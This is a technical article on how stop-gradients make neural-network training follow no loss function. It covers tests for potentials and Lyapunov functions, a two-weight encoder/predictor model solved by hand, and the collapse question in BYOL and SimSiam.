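# Training updates that follow no loss function: what stop-gradient does to learning

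## What it means for training to follow a loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. In the usual account, the network's builders define a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its data, and a computer changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. When training works this way, we can answer most questions about the outcome by studying the loss, because training ends where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby. Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* that most analyses in machine learning implicitly assume that training works this way.

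Many current methods do not fit this account because they contain a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes the computer treat part of the loss as a constant when it works out which way to move the parameters. Programmers use stop-gradients in image and video encoders, reinforcement learning and image generators. The resulting steps are in general not the steps that gradient descent would take on the written loss, and often they are not gradient descent steps on any other function either.

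The standard puzzle involves image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called its representation. A second, smaller network, the predictor, takes the representation of one crop of an image and predicts the representation of another crop of the same image. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual representations. If the encoder gives the same output for every image and the predictor copies its input, every prediction is correct and the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. But the encoder is useless, an outcome researchers call collapse.

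BYOL (Grill et al., 2020) and SimSiam (Chen and He, 2021) both train with this loss and produce useful encoders, which would be unlikely if training followed the loss. SimSiam places a stop-gradient on the representation that the predictor is trained to match, while BYOL computes that representation with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) prove that neither procedure minimizes the written loss in general, and that when they converge, they generally do not end at a collapsed solution. However, the same paper reports that small simulations can still end at trivial solutions.

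### Gradient descent as motion along a field

Write θ for the list of all parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which L rises fastest. Gradient descent repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the learning rate η is a small positive number. One can picture an arrow attached to every parameter setting, giving the direction in which training would move from there. This collection of arrows is the update field, F(θ), and for gradient descent F(θ) = −∇L(θ). With small steps the path of training stays close to a solution of the differential equation dθ/dt = F(θ), and most of the theory concerns this continuous version. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, caution that discrete steps need a more delicate analysis, so a proof of convergence in continuous time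 is a first requirement for real training and no guarantee of it.

Any rule that computes a direction from the current parameters has an update field, whether or not it follows a loss. The field F is conservative if F = −∇Φ for some function Φ, called its potential. A fixed point is a parameter setting where F is zero, so training that starts there stays there. An attractor is a fixed point, cycle or other set that training approaches from everywhere nearby. A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby paths approach and then go round indefinitely.

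Conservative fields deserve their special place because of one line of calculus. Along the path of training, the chain rule gives

dΦ/dt = ∇Φ · F = −‖∇Φ‖²,

so the potential falls at every moment except at a fixed point. Training therefore cannot go round a loop, since it would have to come back to a height it had already left. And if a fixed point attracts its whole neighbourhood, Φ must be higher everywhere around it, which makes it a local minimum. These two facts justify the habit of reading the end of training off the loss.

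If a field has no potential, both facts can fail. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) compares such fields to M. C. Escher's impossible staircases, on which one can walk forever without getting lower. Its drawings include two of these fields. In one, every path still spirals into the fixed point. In the other, the fixed point repels and the paths settle on a limit cycle around it. So the absence of a potential does not by itself determine where training goes.

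A fixed point does not necessarily attract training that starts near it, and this distinction is important in the encoder puzzle. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) analyses a model with two data points that learns from its own outputs. The collapsed state is a fixed point of this training. With a stop-gradient, and for one range of the model's settings, the collapsed state is unstable, so training that starts slightly away from it moves further away.

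### What a stop-gradient computes

Software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow handles a loss in two passes. The forward pass computes its value, and the backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back to the parameters to get the derivatives. A stop-gradient (`detach` in PyTorch, `stop_gradient` in TensorFlow, sg(·) in formulas) returns its input unchanged in the forward pass but has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. No ordinary function does both, because a function that returns its input has a derivative of one. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) makes this point and treats sg as a symbol in a formal calculus, with rules for how derivatives act on it.

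A cleaner description, which both Ponce and colleagues and Shen and colleagues use, keeps two copies of the parameters:

1. Rewrite the loss as a function O(θ, ξ), with ξ in every place that lies inside a stop-gradient and θ everywhere else.
2. Differentiate O with respect to θ only, holding ξ still.
3. Set ξ = θ.

The third step produces the semi-gradient, g(θ), a name that Shen and colleagues take from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Training moves θ along F(θ) = −g(θ). The quantity inside the stop-gradient is the target. The nominal loss is the value of the written expression, L(θ) = O(θ, θ). Its true gradient is the sum of the derivatives of O in its first and second slots, both taken at ξ = θ, and a stop-gradient keeps only the first of these.

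One parameter is enough to show how much this can change. Compare the losses

½θ²  and  ½(θ − sg(2θ))².

The values of a loss that contains a stop-gradient do not determine the update. The losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 2 sg(θ))², where sg is the stop-gradient, are equal at every θ, since θ − 2θ = −θ. They have the same plot, with a minimum at zero. The first has gradient θ, so training moves in the direction −θ and ends at zero. The second is O(θ, ξ) = ½(θ − 2ξ)², with ξ the stopped copy of θ. Its derivative in θ is θ − 2ξ, which equals −θ when ξ = θ. Training therefore moves in the direction +θ, away from the minimum, and the reported loss grows without limit.

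### Two tests for a potential

An update field F follows a loss if F = −∇Φ for some function Φ, called its potential. The symmetry test for whether a smooth potential exists uses the Jacobian J, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th component of F with respect to the j-th parameter. If F = −∇Φ, that entry is minus the second derivative of Φ with respect to θᵢ and θⱼ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function, so J must be symmetric. A smooth field that fails this test at any point has no smooth potential, and a smooth field that passes it at every point of the full parameter space has one.

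For a stop-gradient update, differentiating F(θ) = −g(θ) gives two matrices: the second derivatives of O within its first slot, and the mixed second derivatives, taken once in θ and once in ξ. The first matrix is always symmetric, so the update passes the test only if the mixed matrix is symmetric too. The mixed matrix records how the j-th parameter, acting through the target, changes the update to the i-th. Symmetry requires this influence to equal the influence in the opposite direction, which a stop-gradient does not guarantee.

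Goldstein and colleagues give an example with two parameters, a constant d, and the loss (θ₁d)² − (θ₁(d − sg(θ₂)))². The semi-gradient in θ₁ is 2θ₁θ₂(2d − θ₂). The semi-gradient in θ₂ is zero, because θ₂ appears only behind the stop-gradient. The derivative of the first with respect to θ₂ is 4θ₁(d − θ₂), while the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁ is zero. These are equal only if θ₁ = 0 or θ₂ = d, so no potential exists. They differ because θ₂ affects the update to θ₁, but θ₁ has no effect on the update to θ₂. The BYOL paper conjectured that its training follows the gradient of no function, and Ponce and colleagues use the same test to prove this for encoders with predictors and a squared-distance loss.

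The second test needs no derivatives of F. It adds up the component of F in the direction of travel around a closed path through parameter space. If F = −∇Φ, this sum is the total drop in Φ along the path, which is zero because the path ends where it started. A field is conservative exactly when the sum is zero for every closed path, or equivalently, when any two routes between the same end points give the same sum.

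Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, apply this to their own training rule, which follows the gradient of a main loss and adds the gradient of a helper loss only where the two point in broadly the same direction. In their counterexample, the main loss is aθ₁ everywhere, and the helper loss is aθ₁ inside one unit square and zero outside it. A path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) that goes up and then right misses the square, so the sum along it is 2a. A path that goes right and then up crosses the square, where the rule adds the helper gradient, so the sum is 3a. Because the sum depends on the path, the rule has no potential.

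The linear field F(θ) = −Mθ, where M is a fixed square matrix, is simple enough to test both ways by hand. Its Jacobian is −M everywhere, so it passes the symmetry test exactly when M is symmetric, and the potential is then ½θᵀMθ. For the loop test, suppose there are two parameters and M has rows (a, b) and (c, d). The loop runs anticlockwise around the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its four sides contribute −a/2, −c − d/2, a/2 + b and d/2, in that order. The total is b − c, which is zero exactly when M is symmetric. With more parameters, the same loop in the plane of θᵢ and θⱼ gives Mᵢⱼ − Mⱼᵢ.

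The tests can disagree if the field has a hole, a point where it is undefined. Du and colleagues give an example, apparently unintentionally. They add a vector field to the gradient of θ₁² + θ₂², and the sum is (−θ₂, θ₁) divided by θ₁² + θ₂², which circulates around the origin. Its Jacobian is symmetric wherever the field is defined, but its integral around any circle centred on the origin is 2π, and their training runs went in circles instead of converging. When a field has singularities, passing the symmetry test near each point is therefore not enough to show that the field follows a loss.

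A training method can still have a potential when its network contains functions with kinks, as many networks do. Derivatives do not exist at a kink, so the symmetry test does not strictly apply to these networks, even without a stop-gradient. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) shows that ordinary automatic differentiation of such functions still gives a conservative field, in a generalized sense that allows several values at a kink.

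### Any field can be written as a stop-gradient update

How strange can a stop-gradient update be? Take the loss

½‖θ − sg(T(θ))‖²,

where T is any rule that assigns one parameter setting to another. With two copies it reads O(θ, ξ) = ½‖θ − T(ξ)‖². The derivative in θ is θ − T(ξ), and setting ξ = θ gives the semi-gradient θ − T(θ). The update field is therefore

F(θ) = T(θ) − θ.

Training moves θ directly towards T(θ), which changes as θ does. Fixed points are the settings where T(θ) = θ. With a learning rate of one, each step replaces θ with T(θ), so training applies T repeatedly. Shen and colleagues note the same equivalence for updates to whole functions, and point out that it covers problems people don't usually think of as fixed-point problems.

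Since T can be any function, we can pick any vector field F and set T(θ) = θ + F(θ), which makes the update F. So every vector field on parameter space, including those with spirals, cycles or chaos, is the semi-gradient update of a squared distance. Balduzzi and colleagues state this result for smooth fields, using a different construction. They give each parameter its own term, which is the integral of that parameter's component of F along its own axis, with all the other parameters behind a stop-gradient. Differentiating the term recovers the component.

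This result is about what the notation can express. It rules out any general theorem of the form "training with a squared-error loss and a stop-gradient converges". It does not imply that the methods people use behave wildly, because each has a particular target whose structure one can study.

For losses built this way, the zeros of the nominal loss locate the fixed points but don't show which of them attract. Here θ − T(θ) = −F(θ), so the nominal loss is ½‖F(θ)‖², half the squared length of the update, which is zero exactly at the fixed points. The field −F has the same nominal loss at every θ and the same fixed points, but it reverses every update, so a point that attracts under F repels under −F. The pair of one-parameter losses above is an example.

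Some engineers design the update directly instead of deriving it from a loss. *Beyond scalar losses* (2026), on image segmentation, leaves the forward pass unchanged and overwrites the backward pass of the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. For a probability p with correct label y, the code can replace the chain rule's factor p(1 − p) with |y − p|, along with a correction near p = 0 and p = 1. The code still displays the original loss, but the designers choose the update field.

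### No potential does not mean that nothing falls

The claim that an update lowers no function is much stronger than the claim that it is not the gradient of any function. An update can lower some function even if it is not the gradient of any.

A Lyapunov function never increases during training. It is strict if it decreases everywhere except at fixed points. Every potential is a strict Lyapunov function, but training can move downhill on a Lyapunov function without following the direction of steepest descent. *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) restates a classical theorem that does not require a potential. If a Lyapunov function has an isolated minimum at a fixed point, that point is stable, meaning that paths that start close enough stay close. If the function is also strict, nearby paths converge to the point.

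The Jacobian of F(θ) = (−θ₁ + θ₂, −θ₁ − θ₂) has off-diagonal entries 1 and −1, so the field fails the symmetry test at every point. Yet ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) decreases along every path at the rate θ₁² + θ₂², and every path spirals into the origin. A field can therefore fail the symmetry test and still have a strict Lyapunov function. Without the inward pull, the field becomes F(θ) = (θ₂, −θ₁) and its paths are circles. No function can keep decreasing around a closed loop, because it must return to its starting value, so a field whose paths include such a loop has no strict Lyapunov function.

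The largest family of fields with a Lyapunov function and usually no potential is

F(θ) = −M(θ)∇L(θ),

where M(θ) is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that may vary with θ. (Positive definite means that vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero vector v.) Along training dL/dt = −∇LᵀM∇L, which is negative wherever the gradient is not zero. Yet the derivatives of M enter the Jacobian and generally spoil its symmetry. With L = ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) and M diagonal with entries 1 + θ₂² and 1, the field is (−(1 + θ₂²)θ₁, −θ₂). One off-diagonal entry of its Jacobian is −2θ₁θ₂ and the other is zero, while L falls all the way to the origin. For such a field the minima of L remain the right place to look for the end of training. *Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm* (2026) analyses an optimization method of this form and describes it as ordinary gradient descent in a space whose measure of distance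 changes from point to point.

Several of the most widely used optimizers rescale gradients in this way. RMSProp and Adam give each parameter its own learning rate ηᵢ, so that the update is −ηᵢ∂L/∂θᵢ. Even with constant rates, the symmetry test requires ηᵢ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ to equal ηⱼ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, which fails whenever the rates differ and the second derivative is not zero. Balduzzi and colleagues note that the rescaled gradient need not be the gradient of any function but still has a positive inner product with the true gradient, so stepping against it lowers L if the steps are small enough. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) proves this for a group of such algorithms and adds that the permissible step size depends on the current state of the network. The inner-product argument does not cover Adam's averaging over past gradients.

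Du and colleagues' rule belongs here too. It has no potential, as the two paths showed. The rule adds the helper gradient only where its inner product with the main gradient is not negative, so the update's inner product with the main gradient is never smaller than the main gradient's squared length. With small enough steps, training therefore converges to critical points of the main loss, where its gradient is zero.

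Conversely, *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) shows that if a continuous update lowers L, then at each moment it equals some symmetric positive definite matrix times −∇L, and gives an explicit formula for the matrix. As the angle between the update and −∇L approaches a right angle, the matrix's largest eigenvalue grows relative to its smallest. At a right angle, L stops falling and no such matrix exists. The relation can also break down at a fixed point. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) gives the example of dx/dt = −x with the function x⁴. The function falls along every path, but the factor relating its gradient to the update is 4x², which is zero at x = 0 and so isn't a valid measure of distance there. Away from such points, an update lowers L exactly when it is a positive definite matrix times −∇L.

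However, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find L. The nominal loss of a stop-gradient method, the obvious candidate, can rise at every step, as in the earlier example ½(θ − sg(2θ))². For each method, someone has to find a function that falls or show that none exists.

Rescaling the learning rates can also destabilize a fixed point when the underlying field has no Lyapunov function of this sort. For example, the origin attracts under the field F(θ) = (θ₁ − 2θ₂, 2θ₁ − 2θ₂), since the Jacobian has trace −1 and determinant 2, and for two parameters a negative trace with a positive determinant means attraction. Cutting the learning rate of θ₂ to a quarter of its value raises the trace to +½ and leaves the determinant positive, so the origin repels. No choice of positive rates could do this to gradient descent at an ordinary minimum. Balduzzi and colleagues report a milder effect in a two-parameter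 example written with a stop-gradient. When they divided one learning rate by eight, training became extremely sensitive to noise and did not stay near the fixed point for long. The point still attracts in the noiseless equations, so the change amplified the noise.

With a single parameter the question of a potential never arises. The Jacobian is one number, which equals its own transpose, and

Φ(θ) = −∫₀^θ F(s) ds

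is a potential for any continuous F. It need not look like the nominal loss. For ½(θ − sg(2θ))² the field is F(θ) = θ and the potential is −½θ², the nominal loss turned upside down. Training does descend a function in this case, and the minimum on the plotted curve is that function's peak. Two parameters are the fewest for which the integral can depend on the route, and so the fewest for which a potential can fail to exist.

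## A network with two weights, solved by hand

A network with only two parameters already shows most of this behaviour, and we can solve it on paper. The encoder multiplies its input by a number a, and the predictor multiplies the result by a number b. The data come in pairs (x, y), two noisy views of the same underlying quantity, much as two crops show the same image. The network computes bax from the first view and tries to match ay, the encoder's output for the second. The loss is

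½E(bax − sg(ay))² + ½λ(a² + b²),

where E is the average over all pairs. The last term is weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, and λ sets its strength.

The two-weight example also applies to some larger networks. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) studies linear encoders and predictors of any size. Under simplifying assumptions about the data and the predictor, it finds that a large network behaves like a collection of separate two-weight networks once the encoder and predictor line up.

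The data enter the problem only through ρ = E[x²], τ = E[xy] and E[y²]. The numerical examples below use ρ = E[y²] = 3, τ = 2 and λ = 0.1. These moments would arise if x and y were two views of a signal with variance 2, each with its own independent noise of variance 1.

### The update and its missing potential

With the target ay held constant, the derivative of the squared-error term is E[(bax − ay)bx] = b(baρ − aτ) in a, and E[(bax − ay)ax] = a(baρ − aτ) in b. Adding weight decay and reversing the signs gives the update, where a′ and b′ are the rates of change during training:

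a′ = −b(baρ − aτ) − λa,

b′ = −a(baρ − aτ) − λb.

The symmetry test compares the derivative of a′ with respect to b, which is aτ − 2abρ, with the derivative of b′ with respect to a, which is 2aτ − 2abρ. They differ by aτ, so there is no potential unless τ = 0, meaning the two views are uncorrelated. Ponce and colleagues derive a matrix condition for linear networks of any size, which reduces to aτ = 0 with one input and one output. The extra aτ arises because the target depends on a but not on b.

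The loop test also shows that the update is not a gradient. Going anticlockwise round the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the (a, b) plane gives contributions of −0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.05 from the four sides, and these total 1, not 0. For a rectangle of width A and height B with one corner at the origin, the total is τA²B/2. The terms in ρ and λ cancel because together they are the gradient of −½ρa²b² − ½λ(a² + b²).

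### What happens without the stop-gradient

If we remove the stop-gradient, training follows the true gradient of the nominal loss. The update to b stays the same, since b never appeared in the target. The update to a gains a term and becomes

a′ = −a[E(bx − y)² + λ].

The bracket has a positive lower bound, so a always moves towards zero. The average squared error is smallest at b = τ/ρ, where it equals E[y²] − τ²/ρ = 5/3, so a shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(5/3 + λ)t). The network therefore collapses even without weight decay, unless y is an exact multiple of x. Tian and colleagues proved the corresponding result for larger linear networks, assuming that the shrinking rate stays above some positive number, and Ponce and colleagues later removed that assumption for λ > 0.

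Both the prediction bax and the target ay contain a factor of a, so the network can reduce its error by shrinking a, without improving its predictions. A stop-gradient removes this pressure to shrink a, because the update to a no longer includes a's effect on the target.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, show the same contrast in a trained image classifier. They trained one network to represent handwritten digits and another to represent the digits' labels, with a single linear layer as the predictor. Without a stop-gradient, training accuracy rose and then fell, even though the loss kept falling, and the representations of different labels moved closer together. With a stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high while the loss levelled off at a higher value. This was one run of 200 epochs (passes through the data), and they note that rare collapses can still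 occur over longer runs.

### Why training cannot cycle

Restoring the stop-gradient leaves us with a field that has no potential, so nothing yet rules out cycles. But the two updates share a factor. If r = a(τ − ρb), then

a′ = br − λa and b′ = ar − λb.

Multiply the first by a and the second by b, and subtract. The terms in r cancel, which leaves

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²).

So a² − b² decays as exp(−2λt), regardless of the data. At λ = 0.1 it halves every 3.5 units of time, where one unit is 1/η steps at learning rate η.

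This rules out cycles. On a closed loop, a² − b² would have to return to its starting value, which is possible only if it is zero throughout. The loop would then lie on the lines b = a and b = −a, where training moves in one dimension and cannot reverse direction. Training also cannot diverge to infinity. b falls whenever it is above τ/ρ and rises whenever it is negative, so it stays bounded. The difference between a² and b² shrinks, so a stays bounded too. Every path therefore approaches the two lines and ends at a fixed point on one of them.

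The cancellation occurs for any r, even without a stop-gradient. One example is the r that arises when a two-weight network is trained with an ordinary loss to multiply its input by a fixed number. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) uses this network as its first example of a conserved quantity, showing that without weight decay, the difference between the squares of the two weights stays constant for any data set. Tian and colleagues proved the matrix version for encoders and predictors, and it holds whether the target is the encoder's current output or comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

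### Three fixed points on a line

On the line b = a the update is

a′ = −a(ρa² − τa + λ).

The derivative a′ is zero at a = 0 and at the two roots of the quadratic, (τ ± √(τ² − 4ρλ))/(2ρ). With the chosen numbers, τ² − 4ρλ is 2.8 and the roots are 0.0544 and 0.6122. Between 0 and 0.0544, a′ is negative, so a shrinks to 0 and training collapses. Between the two roots a′ is positive, and above 0.6122 it is negative, so a approaches 0.6122 from either side.

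At a = b = 0.05, just below the threshold of 0.0544, a′ is −0.000375 and both weights go to zero. At a = b = 0.06, just above it, a′ is +0.000552 and both weights grow to 0.612. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights take about 4,900 steps to shrink to 0.005 in the first case and about 3,100 steps to reach 0.6 in the second.

The network collapses if a starts too close to zero, but learns if a starts slightly larger. Near zero, the signal from the data is τa², because it has to pass through both weights, while weight decay shrinks a with strength λa. When a is small enough, the linear term is larger than the quadratic one, so a shrinks to zero. For larger a, the signal from the data is stronger than weight decay, and a grows until the term ρa³ stops the growth.

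The table gives the numbers for all three points. The rate is the growth rate of a small displacement along the line, so a point with a negative rate is attracting along that line.

| a = b | Rate along the line | Nominal loss without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 0.0544 | +0.091 | 0.004 |
| 0.6122 | −1.024 | 0.314 |

Displacements away from the line also shrink, at rate 2λ = 0.2 near the two nonzero points and at rate 0.1 near the origin. The point at 0.0544 is therefore a saddle, since nearby weights move toward the line but away from the point along it.

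If we replace a with −a, a′ changes sign and b′ stays the same, so the left half of the plane mirrors the right half. The other line therefore adds fixed points at (−0.0544, 0.0544) and (−0.6122, 0.6122), for a total of five. Neither line has a fixed point where b is negative, and training there leads to the origin.

*PhiNets* (2024) reduces SimSiam to one variable by assuming that the weights are already balanced, and concludes that a predictor that starts negative always collapses. That is correct on the lines, but not for every start in the plane. From a = 1, b = −0.1, the rate b′ is 2.31, so b soon becomes positive and training goes on to 0.612.

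### The check against Proposition 4.11

In Proposition 4.11, Ponce and colleagues consider an input that is a single number and a representation with several components, so a is a vector and the predictor is a matrix B. They state that nonzero fixed points exist exactly when Δ = τ² − 4ρλ is not negative. At these points, a lies on one of two spheres around the origin, with radii (|τ| − √Δ)/2ρ and (|τ| + √Δ)/2ρ. Fixed points on the inner sphere are saddles, and those on the outer sphere are stable.

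The proposition assumes more components in the representation than in the input, so it does not strictly cover a two-weight network. But its formulas agree with the direct calculation. In one dimension each sphere is a pair of points, ±0.0544 and ±0.6122, and the formula for the predictor reduces to b = |a| for positive τ. The paper's growth rate, 2λ − |τ| times the radius, gives +0.091 and −1.024, as in the table. (The last line of its proof prints Δ in one place where √Δ belongs, which would give 0.152 and −1.714. The signs are unaffected, so the conclusion stands.)

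The proposition's claim that the outer fixed points are asymptotically stable is correct for two weights, where the fixed points are isolated. By the paper's definition, training that starts close to an asymptotically stable point converges to that point. This fails when the representation has two or more components, because every point of the outer sphere is then a fixed point, and training that starts at a neighbouring point on the sphere stays there. Training that starts near the sphere still converges to the sphere, and the starting values determine where on it training ends.

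The condition Δ ≥ 0 also limits weight decay. Nonzero fixed points exist only when λ ≤ τ²/4ρ, which is one third here. With stronger weight decay, the weights collapse to zero from every starting point. Weight decay makes the encoder and predictor equally large, so the encoder learns whatever the predictor learns, but it also makes the origin an attractor and enlarges the set of starting points that lead to it. Tian and colleagues point out both effects.

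### The loss ranks the outcomes the wrong way round

Without weight decay, the nominal loss on the line b = a is ½a²(3a² − 4a + 3), which is zero at collapse and 0.314 at the useful fixed point. Its derivative, 3a(2a² − 2a + 1), is positive for every positive a, so as training moves a from 0.06 to 0.612, the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.314. Someone watching only the loss curve would conclude that training had failed. When training starts from a = b = 1 instead, the loss falls from 1 to 0.314. Ponce and colleagues plot the loss along two sample paths of a slightly larger network and find that it falls steadily on one but not on the other, as one would expect if the direction depends on where training starts.

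The final value of the loss is also largely arbitrary. The update contains ρ and τ but not E[y²], because the stop-gradient removed the only term containing it. If we add independent noise to y until E[y²] is 10, every training path stays the same, but the loss at 0.612 rises from 0.314 to 1.63. Ponce and colleagues rely on this kind of change to the data in their proof that stop-gradient training does not minimize the original loss.

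Along the line, however, training has one dimension to move in, so it does descend a function:

Φ(a) = ρa⁴/4 − τa³/3 + λa²/2.

This function is 0 at collapse, 0.00005 at the saddle and −0.029 at 0.612. It is therefore lower at the useful fixed point than at collapse, the reverse of the nominal loss. The saddle, at 0.0544, is a low ridge between two valleys, and training that starts at 0.05 ends at collapse, in the shallower valley. So the function's lowest point doesn't tell us where training ends, as with ordinary gradient descent on a loss that has several minima. Which fixed point is lower also depends on the weight decay λ. For λ between 8/27 and 1/3, about 0.296 to 0.333, the larger fixed point still attracts but is higher than collapse.

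Away from the line there is no potential, but there is a Lyapunov function. Let D = a² − b², which we know decays at rate 2λ. In terms of D, the update to b is

b′ = −Φ′(b) + D(τ − ρb),

where Φ′ is the derivative of Φ. The first part is descent on Φ, and the second is a disturbance that fades as the weights come into balance. A large enough penalty on D should then outweigh the disturbance. Take

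W(a, b) = Φ(b) + 16(a² − b²)².

With λ = 0.1, W changes at the rate −Φ′(b)² + (τ − ρb)Φ′(b)D − 6.4D². If b starts between −1 and 1, it stays there, so |τ − ρb| is at most 5. The middle term is too small to make the rate positive, since 5² < 4 × 6.4. The rate is zero only when Φ′(b) and D are both zero, which happens only at the five fixed points. W is therefore a strict Lyapunov function for all these starting points. Its local minima are the origin and the two points at distance 0.612 from each axis, which are exactly the attractors. For a wider range of b, replacing 16 with a larger number gives the same result.

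Finding W took knowledge of the solution, in particular of the decay of a² − b². Nothing in the written loss suggests it.

### Without weight decay

Setting λ = 0 changes the picture considerably. The update becomes

a′ = ab(τ − ρb) and b′ = a²(τ − ρb),

and instead of five fixed points there are two whole lines of them. One is a = 0 with any b, where the encoder has collapsed. The other is b = τ/ρ = 2/3 with any a, where the predictor is the best possible. The cross-derivatives still differ by aτ, since λ never entered that difference, so the field is still not conservative.

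Now consider V = (ρb − τ)². By the chain rule,

dV/dt = 2ρ(ρb − τ)b′ = −2ρa²(ρb − τ)².

This is negative unless a = 0 or b = τ/ρ, that is, except at the fixed points. V is a strict Lyapunov function, and a simpler one than W. V also has a plain relation to the written loss, which we can rearrange as

(a²/2ρ)[V + ρE[y²] − τ²].

The factor a² is the size of the representation, and the bracket measures the predictor's error relative to that size. Full gradient descent can lower the loss by shrinking either factor, and shrinking a² to zero brings the loss to zero. With the stop-gradient, training lowers V, while a² may rise or fall.

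V is zero along the whole line b = 2/3, so it does not determine which fixed point training reaches. That depends on a² − b², which stays constant without weight decay. Each path therefore follows a curve of constant a² − b² and stops where it first meets the line b = 2/3 or the line a = 0. From a = 0.01, b = 0.3, a² − b² is −0.0899, so training ends at b = 0.667 and a = 0.595. From a = 0.5, b = 1, the path reaches a = 0 at b = 0.866, before b can fall to 0.667, and the encoder collapses even without weight decay. V falls along that path too, from 1 to 0.36, so a strict Lyapunov function does not rule out bad fixed points.

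An ordinary loss can have the same indeterminacy. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) treats a two-weight network that learns to multiply its input by a positive number α. Every pair of weights with product α is a minimum, and if both weights start positive and training converges, the initial difference between their squares determines which minimum it reaches. Near zero, however, the stop-gradient makes a whole region of starts end in collapse, whereas in the phase portrait of a two-weight network with a true loss in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), the origin is a saddle and only starts on one line through it end there.

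At λ = 0, the network collapses if the predictor b starts positive and too large, with b² − a² ≥ (τ/ρ)² = 0.444, or if b starts negative with |b| ≥ |a|. Tian and colleagues give a simpler condition for avoiding collapse, a² > b² at the start. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the start at (0.01, 0.3) doesn't meet it and still avoids collapse.

When a is small, its growth rate is b(τ − ρb), which is positive exactly when b lies between 0 and τ/ρ. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, generalize this to linear encoders with many weights, where each direction of the representation has its own ratio of growth to shrinkage. With two weights and positive b, the ratio is τ/(ρb), and a collapsed encoder starts to recover if the ratio exceeds one. Scaling down the predictor raises the ratio. Using a slowly updated copy of the encoder as the target changes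 how fast a grows, but not whether it grows.

Weight decay subtracts λ from the growth rate, which is then positive only for b between 0.0544 and 0.6122, the same two numbers as before. If b starts in this range, a nearly collapsed encoder can grow for a while. But while a is tiny, the update to b is almost entirely weight decay, so b falls towards 0.0544. If a hasn't grown enough by the time b gets there, both weights go to zero.

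### When the predictor learns faster

The relative speed of the two weights also affects where training ends. If the predictor's learning rate is α times the encoder's, still without weight decay, the conserved quantity becomes a² − b²/α, so a faster predictor has to start larger to cause collapse. Tian and colleagues take this as a reason why fast predictors help in practice. But a faster predictor can also leave the encoder smaller. From a = b = 0.05, equal rates lead to a = 0.667. With α = 100, b still reaches 0.667 but a stops at 0.083, because the predictor adapts to the data before the encoder has time to grow.

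In the limit, the predictor is always optimal (b = τ/ρ) and a′ is zero, so the encoder can neither collapse nor grow. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the corresponding result for larger linear models, where the representation's columns keep their lengths and the angles between them during training and can only rotate together. The result requires both the stop-gradient and the optimal predictor. With the full gradient and b = τ/ρ, the update is a′ = −5a/3, and the encoder collapses. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested both requirements on randomly generated decision problems with two-column representations. The columns began to collapse when gradients could flow into the target, and also with the stop-gradient in place but noise added to the optimal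 predictor.

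## Image and video encoders trained to predict themselves

BYOL and SimSiam are large versions of the two-weight network. A deep encoder replaces the weight a, a small predictor network replaces b, and the inputs are random crops of photographs with altered colours. Both methods rescale the prediction and the target to length one before comparing them, so the loss depends only on the angle between them. We write θ for the encoder's weights and ψ for the predictor's.

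In BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, a second copy of the encoder computes the target. Its weights ξ receive no gradient. After every training step they move a little towards the encoder's weights:

ξ ← αξ + (1 − α)θ.

The decay rate α starts at 0.996 in the main runs, so the copy is roughly an average of the encoder over the last 250 steps.

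At α = 1 the copy never changes, so the targets are fixed and training is true gradient descent on an ordinary loss. Grill and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by freezing the encoder and fitting a linear classifier to its output. An encoder trained to match a frozen random network reached 18.8%, while the random network itself scored 1.4%. This result motivated BYOL, because an encoder that improves by imitating a bad target can then supply the next target. Accuracy was 72.5% at α = 0.99 and 0.3% at α = 0, where the target comes from the encoder's current weights.

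The collapsed encoder has the lowest possible loss, yet training does not reach that solution. To explain this, the BYOL paper noted that the updates to ξ do not follow the gradient of the loss, and conjectured that "there is no loss L such that BYOL's dynamics is a gradient descent" on L in θ and ξ together.

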